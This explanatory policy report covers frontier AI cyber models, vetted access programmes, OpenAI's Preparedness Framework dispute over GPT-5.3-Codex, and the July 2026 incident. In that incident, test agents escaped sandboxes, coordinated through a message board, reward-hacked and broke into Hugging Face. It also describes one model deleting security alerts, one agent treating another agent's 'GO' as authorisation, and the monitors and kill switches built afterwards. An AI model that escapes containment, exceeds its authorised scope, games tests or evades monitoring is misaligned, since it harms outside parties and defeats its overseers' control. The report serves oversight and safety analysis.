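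In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a wider release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic gave its partners a version of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, without cyber safeguards.

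In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes the tiers. Individual researchers can apply for the first, which covers tasks such as responding to intrusions and analysing malware. Only organisations can get the second, which covers attacking a client's network to test it. Glasswing's members moved to the third, which is for specialised access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks on identity and security.

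Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. That is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how well vetting works without filters, because Fable is a public model with strict filters and Mythos had few users.

### What replaces the filters

OpenAI acknowledges that vetting does not remove all risk. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, the company said that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". The Claude models that broke into real systems during tests were also running without cyber safeguards, though for evaluation rather than for customer use.

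The two companies use other measures in place of the filters. OpenAI verifies customers' identities, monitors them, restricts what they may use the model for and requires them to sign legal attestations. It has also announced that individual Daybreak accounts must use hardware security keys, and by default it accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists further conditions that may apply to security firms using its models on behalf of clients, including defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it retain their data. Those in the first tier have until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the kind of credential that the criminal in the September report stole.

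| Measure | Effect on a malicious user | Effect on a model that oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and legal attestations | Keep out some impostors and deter others | None |
| Hardware keys, stronger logins and approved networks | Make a stolen account harder to use | None, because they control who can reach the model and not what it can reach |
| Monitoring, logging and data retention | Help investigators identify the user | Help investigators find the violation, but prevent harm only if someone can stop the model in time |
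| Defined testing scopes and human oversight | Make an attack outside the agreed targets easier to notice | Give the model a clear limit and a person to enforce it |
| Training the model to stay within scope | Little, if the user can list the victim as an authorised target | Makes violations less likely |

Most of the measures at the top of the table deal with the customer. For a while, Anthropic's partners had less protection against the model itself. On August 31, 2026, the company asked outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices, including stating the model's limits in every prompt and monitoring it so they could stop it if it exceeded those limits. Anthropic was still developing similar practices for partners who already had Claude Mythos 5.

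OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher had authorised. It also built a propensity test inspired by the Hugging Face intrusion. The test gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are easy to break into, and counts an attack on any of them as a violation. According to Riley, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it added safety instructions like those it uses in deployment.

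This is a large improvement, though it comes from one test that OpenAI designed itself. Even 0.07% is seven violations in every 10,000 runs, so the added instructions matter for customers who run the model at scale. The test also can't show what happens when the user lies about what is authorised.

OpenAI still seems to decide who gets each model mainly by what the model can do. GPT-6 Cyber, which has OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability, Critical, went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. At the same time, OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated one level lower, to all Daybreak Red customers, although it had attacked forbidden services in about one run in 18. This order makes more sense as a precaution against malicious customers, who could do more damage with the stronger model, than against a model that oversteps while working for an honest customer, unless GPT-5.6-Cyber's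 weaker hacking or its safety instructions make up for its higher rate of violations.

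## OpenAI's cyber threshold and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, one level above High. Both levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has one list of safeguards against malicious users and another against misaligned models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company had left out the safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI replied that a High rating in cybersecurity did not by itself require them.

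### From a capability to a decision

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion in this version. A tracked capability has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what the tools of 2021 made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. For each category, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes how the harm could come about, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

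Testers run automated evaluations before each deployment the framework covers, including every frontier model meant for customers and significant new agents that only OpenAI's staff will use. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI collects the results in a Capabilities Report. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower checks, such as expert testing.

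If a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the plausible ways it could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, match each one with safeguards and choose a way to measure whether those safeguards work. This goes into a Safeguards Report. The advisory group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Version 2 does not specify the safeguards for Critical models but commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. No model was rated Critical until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave Astra that rating.

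The tests that determine a rating measure only capability. Propensity comes in later, as possible evidence that a safeguard works.

### What a High rating requires

| Category | What a High model can do | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
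| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

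Security controls protect the model and OpenAI's systems against intruders and disloyal staff. They include limited access, stronger logins, constant monitoring of security logs, and a requirement that several people approve important changes.

Cybersecurity has the longest list because a model that can hack might break out of its sandbox or disable its monitors. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks.

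In the table, misuse safeguards apply when customers get the model, and misalignment safeguards apply when OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. No entry requires misalignment safeguards for a model working for customers, although the model that attacked the hospital in the earlier example was working for an honest customer. The procedure could still cover such a case, because OpenAI considers both malicious users and misaligned models when it selects safeguards for a deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, explicitly covers both misuse and misalignment in external deployment.

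In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the new version's attention to misalignment during internal use, which the previous version had covered in a single sentence. But Stein-Perlman criticised the framework because only the cybersecurity category clearly triggered safeguards against misalignment, and tentatively wished that AI self-improvement did too.

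That seems right. A model that helps every researcher at OpenAI would work on the company's own code and experiments, so it might be able to sabotage them without hacking anything. OpenAI writes that self-improvement could create new challenges for human control of AI. It treats High capability in self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made much of the investment in safety and security that a Critical model would need. The security controls would also limit what a High model could reach. Neither the investment nor the controls require anyone to check whether the model is misaligned.

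### The evidence for each safety claim

To show that safeguards are adequate, OpenAI has to address every plausible route to severe harm with at least one of the claims below. The framework gives examples of evidence rather than a fixed checklist.

| Threat | Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness: users cannot get dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Attacks by experts and automated tools, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments |
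| Malicious user | Usage monitoring: OpenAI catches users before they do unacceptable damage | Tests of how many attacks the monitors detect, records of how fast staff respond, and attempts to open several accounts unnoticed |
| Malicious user | Trust-based access: the people who get access will not use it for severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with close monitoring for abuse |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
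| Misaligned model | Value alignment: the model avoids harm in new situations without instructions | Attempts to provoke harmful or deceptive behaviour, and a record of earlier deployments without significant surprises |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment: the model follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests in which the model does as asked, without lying to the user or trying to escape its container |
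| Misaligned model | System oversight: people and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Tests with a deliberately hostile agent, and studies of whether reviewers act on warnings in time |
| Misaligned model | System architecture: the model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Attempts to break the containment, including tests on deliberately weaker versions of it |

Testing safeguards against a malicious user is fairly straightforward, because a tester can behave as the attacker would. Showing that a model has good values is harder. Stein-Perlman argues that behavioural tests cannot give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, since it could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. This objection applies less to tests of oversight and architecture, because testers can train an agent to be as hostile as they like and see whether the defences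 stop it.

Stein-Perlman also objects that the framework does not say how much assurance is enough. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. Because one claim can be enough for a given route, the company could rely on a weak form of evidence alone.

Unlike the others, lack of autonomous capability is a limit of the model rather than a safeguard. A developer can claim it without building anything, but only while the limit lasts.

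### Long-range autonomy

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes tricking people when the plan requires it. Like sandbagging and undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy is one of the framework's "research categories", which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking.

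These categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own. For long-range autonomy, the framework says that a "potential response" is that OpenAI should require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. A model that is High in biology and has long-range autonomy could therefore need one too.

Long-range autonomy also appears in the framework's description of the cyber risk. OpenAI writes that models able to get past sandboxes and monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its control over other risks. The dispute was largely about whether that phrase also limits the safeguards listed beside it.

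### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that OpenAI was already assuming its new models could reach a High rating.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, came out on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity. It treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests:

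- capture-the-flag exercises at a professional level, on which it did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex
- a set of real flaws in web applications, which it exploited 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex
- simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, tracked risk by account and required some users to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the conversation monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI accepted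 the remaining risk, partly because it expected its other safeguards to catch people who got past the monitor.

OpenAI was much less prepared for a misaligned model than for misuse. In the system card, it acknowledges that its cybersecurity work had focused mainly on misuse, and that a model with High hacking ability could make internal deployment more dangerous. It had been monitoring its staff's use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for five months, but the system reviewed activity afterwards, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI says this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

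OpenAI added a note to the system card saying it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and that it would make the wording clearer in future versions.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on February 10. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before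 the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process. It also said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, a conclusion it based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

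### Which reading fits the text

The plain wording favours the Midas Project's reading. In the framework's table, "in conjunction with" appears only in the column describing the risk. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no reference to autonomy. OpenAI does not define "large-scale", but it did not defend the release by arguing that its internal use was small.

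OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the procedure better. Staff are supposed to match safeguards to plausible routes to harm, and the cyber entry describes loss of control over a model only in combination with long-range autonomy. The separate rule for long-range autonomy also slightly supports OpenAI's reading. If a High cyber rating were enough by itself, that rule would add nothing for cyber models, though it would still matter for biology.

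The list of safety claims creates a bigger problem for OpenAI. One of the claims is that a model lacks autonomous capability. If only models with long-range autonomy need safeguards against misalignment, that claim could not apply to any model that needs them. Including it makes more sense if a High cyber model needs a misalignment report by default, and OpenAI can use the report to show that the model cannot act alone. The list is only illustrative, so this does not settle the matter.

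Calvin probably went too far in denying any ambiguity. In April 2025, Stein-Perlman noted that the safeguards might depend on long-range autonomy and that the text was unclear. This supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous, but it also means that an outside reader had publicly pointed out the problem almost ten months before the release, early enough for OpenAI to fix it.

The two readings differ mainly on the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed positive evidence that the model could not act alone, or some other adequate safeguard, whereas under OpenAI's reading, it could skip the misalignment report as long as it had not found long-range autonomy.

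### What the tests showed about autonomy

OpenAI did not have good evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. It acknowledges in the system card that it lacked robust tests and a threshold for this capability, so it relied on indirect measures such as TerminalBench.

Some results support OpenAI's view that the model's autonomy was limited. GPT-5.3-Codex failed simulations that required it to evade a network's defences or intercept its traffic. Irregular, a security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and it solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it.

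Other results suggest the opposite. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". In an early version of one simulation, security alerts stopped the model from finishing, so it found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. Evading detection was part of the assignment, so this is not evidence of misalignment, but it does show a limited form of the ability to get past monitoring, which worried OpenAI in the framework.

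The definitions also overlap. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks, which is close to carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI had said that it could not rule out this level of automation. It would then be hard to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy, unless it lacked a specific ability, such as deceiving people or sustaining an attack for long enough, but the system card doesn't identify any such ability.

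OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it did not treat the model as autonomous because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed safeguards against misalignment even under its own reading of the framework.

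OpenAI's monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but nonzero rates of covert deception, and found that the model was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when instructed to do so. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm, which was the kind of argument OpenAI was making about autonomy.

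### No public ruling

The California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear how California would treat an ambiguous promise in a company's own framework. The state may know more about the case than the public, because SB 53 also requires large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

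A complaint like this might be harder to bring now, because a regulator might judge OpenAI by its newer Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal deployment only in some cases.

Meanwhile, more models reached the level at which the question matters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that staff using a model built for long tasks had seen failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and that the company had paused access to the model. The missed failures are a reason to doubt that indirect tests could have settled the question of autonomy in February.

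The Midas Project renewed its criticism after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, reported that the group's founder argued those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the intrusion does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, but it made the condition OpenAI had relied on much harder to invoke. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework, but the revision was still only a plan.

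## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI went beyond its existing framework in August 2026 because its own models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and because early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The intrusion is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the usual filters to do so. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models had no instruction to target Hugging Face.

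### From the test to Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and on an unreleased research model of similar size. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it.

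Many copies of the models worked as agents on separate tasks. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents shared a service for installing software packages. On July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They also used the service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work.

Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks. They found login details belonging to its users on the public internet and used them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of internal data. The research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.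 In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI discovered its involvement only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, a security alert flagged unusual activity there, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins after the attack. By then, 12 days had passed since the agents first got out of their sandboxes in July.

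### Earlier warnings

Agents had done similar things before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message board to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.

On June 27, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and probing the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents crashed the package service by overloading it. Staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access, so they rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The agents regained internet access the next day.

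OpenAI's staff had responded as they would to an ordinary security problem, by repairing the compromised system. The repair was necessary, but the research model still had the tendencies that had led it to attack the service. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these early signals.

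### Why the agents kept going

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means, explains much of what happened. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and test code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the intrusion, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

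Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They continued because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Some of the agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its chain of thought that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but still leaned towards getting the solution. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, then treated that message as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

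On this evidence, the intrusion counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI did not want the agents to attack Hugging Face and they had enough information to know it was outside their task. The agent that accepted "GO" had much the same weakness that the Chinese espionage group exploited in Claude. Claude believed a human spy and the agent believed another copy of a model, though neither the spy nor the copy had the authority to approve an attack. Training models to check who can authorise an action is a remedy in both cases.

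### A hacking test without the usual filters

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without cyber classifiers and with fewer refusals, because a filter could have made a model fail a task it was capable of completing. It also deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for long-running agents in deployment. Those safeguards restrain a model that oversteps on its own, as well as one directed by a malicious user. The test had no malicious users, so omitting the safeguards would have been reasonable if misuse had been the only danger.

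OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, which checks agents' actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions taken in July.

A developer can measure hacking ability without giving up all of this protection, because a monitor can read a model's chain of thought and alert staff without making the model worse at hacking. OpenAI was already using such monitors for many training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but not for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable to the company, because OpenAI improved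 those monitors after the incident.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that following agents' logs closely is a basic part of monitoring them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitors were missing because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

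That mistake is hard to avoid when safeguards depend on a model's rating. A developer runs tests like ExploitGym to find out how capable a model is, so it runs the first tests before it knows which safeguards the model needs. If it waits for the results before setting up monitoring and isolation, those first tests will run without them.

### Whether the models were already Critical

A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan reported on July 25 that several AI safety experts thought the models had already reached this level. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also thought it met them on a plain reading, because it had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.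 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold works.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company would publish a technical report after finishing its review.

Johnston also pointed out a possible defence. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and it is unclear whether the flaws in this attack were varied or severe enough. But a model given only a broad goal can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, regardless of how severe the flaws are.

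OpenAI's technical report supports the critics on this second route. It says the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments" and that such operations no longer need continuous human direction. OpenAI could argue that the threshold refers to what one model can do, whereas these agents succeeded by pooling the work of many copies. That argument seems weak, because a customer or developer can also run many copies.

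OpenAI has not announced a Critical rating for the research model, and it described Astra as the first model to receive one. Rating the research model Critical would have had little practical effect by then, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it on July 25 and locked away its weights. The rating would have mattered much more in June, when agents were already attacking OpenAI's package service.

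The experts also asked whether OpenAI had the misalignment safeguards that its framework lists for High models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had defended GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but it could hardly use that defence again after its agents had worked independently for days.

OpenAI had some safeguards against misalignment. It monitored most internal coding agents and had rebuilt its protections for long-running models to examine whole sequences of actions, but these safeguards did not cover ExploitGym. Whether this broke the framework depends partly on whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". A research model with only a few human users might not seem to qualify, even if those users run a very large number of agents. But having few users would not have made Hugging Face any safer, so the number of employees using a model is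 a poor guide to when it needs to be monitored.

### Astra's rating

OpenAI was quicker to raise the possibility of a Critical rating for Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and introduced monitoring for every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. It said Astra had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. However, a different unreleased model from the same family had regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service on July 19, using material left behind by other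 agents.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

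OpenAI concluded from these capability results that a model this capable needs safeguards against misuse by malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during development and before release. This went further than the table in version 2 of the framework, which lists misalignment safeguards for cybersecurity only under large-scale internal deployment.

| Route to harm | What OpenAI tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
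|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user | How often the model refused prohibited hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| A misaligned model | How often the model attacked other systems placed as bait near the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 56% | 0% |

The second test is a propensity test based on the capability test that went wrong in July. OpenAI let the safeguards monitor the models but not stop them, so it could see how the models behaved on their own. Astra's score is encouraging, but the test simulates only one known kind of failure and cannot rule out others.

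Astra may also be harder to monitor. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the model seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text, which gives researchers less chance to notice if it is hiding something. OpenAI's monitors check actions as well as reasoning, but they provide less early warning if a model writes down less of its plan.

OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls while it prepared these safeguards, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run that it had put on hold. Four days later, it announced both the Critical rating and that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. If OpenAI had assumed a rating it could not rule out, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, its obligation to halt development would have begun by August 7.

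### Pauses, isolation and monitoring

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and have testers attack them. Some of its graders now assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward the model for recognising that a task is broken or for stopping safely. New training environments teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

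The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, not to that of all OpenAI's computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI requires it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, and whenever Astra-class models use tools for any purpose. OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

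On September 20, an agent in a training task got limited internet access through a gap in the network's filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed.

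Detection had therefore improved greatly since the spring, when activity on the message board went on for weeks, but staff were still slow to stop a model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It later introduced Control Room, a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system works whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their own programs.

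OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a group of computers that is blocked from the internet. It runs each model's work in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the work from the real one. It then has teams of its strongest models try to escape. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Discovering these routes in a deliberate search is much better than during a hacking test, but they are also a reason not to rely on isolation alone.

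### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a given use of a model is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a nuclear plant's.

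The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. They apply when training continues rather than when a model goes to customers or employees, so they would have been relevant to the research model even if OpenAI had never intended to deploy it. But a safety case depends on what its writers know. In June, staff could have described the sandbox as isolated without knowing that agents were already getting out, so the investigations are as important as the initial safety case.

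OpenAI has also begun letting outsiders examine some of this evidence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Safeguards by stage

On November 18, OpenAI set out its safeguards for each stage of a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table follows the detailed account in 日本時事新聞 and also includes the monitoring of customers' tasks that OpenAI announced for Astra.

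| Stage | What the model can reach | Measures against malicious users | Measures against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An offline environment | Not listed separately | Isolation, monitoring of all frontier models' work, and a central stop system |
| Internal deployment | The internet, employees' messages, OpenAI's source code and its infrastructure | The same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as in public products | Alignment tests before release to staff, automatic review of risky actions, and monitoring for leaks of confidential data |
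| External deployment | Customers' tasks and systems | Classifiers, tests against jailbreaks, investigations of accounts, and vetted access to the riskiest abilities | Further alignment tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and monitors that can stop unauthorised actions |

This arrangement still separates misuse from misalignment, but the distinction has less effect on when protection begins. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. Once employees use the model for real work, isolation would make it much less useful, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Protection against deliberate attackers becomes much more important when the model is released to the public, but protection against misalignment continues. OpenAI's investigators look for both malicious customers and misaligned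 behaviour by the model.

Astra's safeguards show why the split between misuse and misalignment is still useful within a stage. Refusing an attacker's requests and leaving a nearby server alone require different tests, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other. The stages start from what a model can currently reach, which adds a check that version 2 of the framework lacked. ExploitGym would now fall under the research stage, where OpenAI monitors all frontier models' work, including tests that need the cyber classifiers switched off.

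The arrangement also makes moving a model between stages an important decision. An internal model has access to OpenAI's code and messages before it has completed the testing required for public release, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. A safety review that considered only employee misuse would miss much of the danger, because the model could damage the company's own systems while helping an honest engineer.

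As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework. In September, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases, and the November arrangement is a separate document. Version 2 therefore still has no detailed list of safeguards for Critical models, even though OpenAI has released some. The newer commitments may protect people just as well, but critics would find it harder to hold OpenAI to a set of blog posts than to one framework with clear requirements.

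## Claude's intrusions into real systems during tests, and how Anthropic reclassified them

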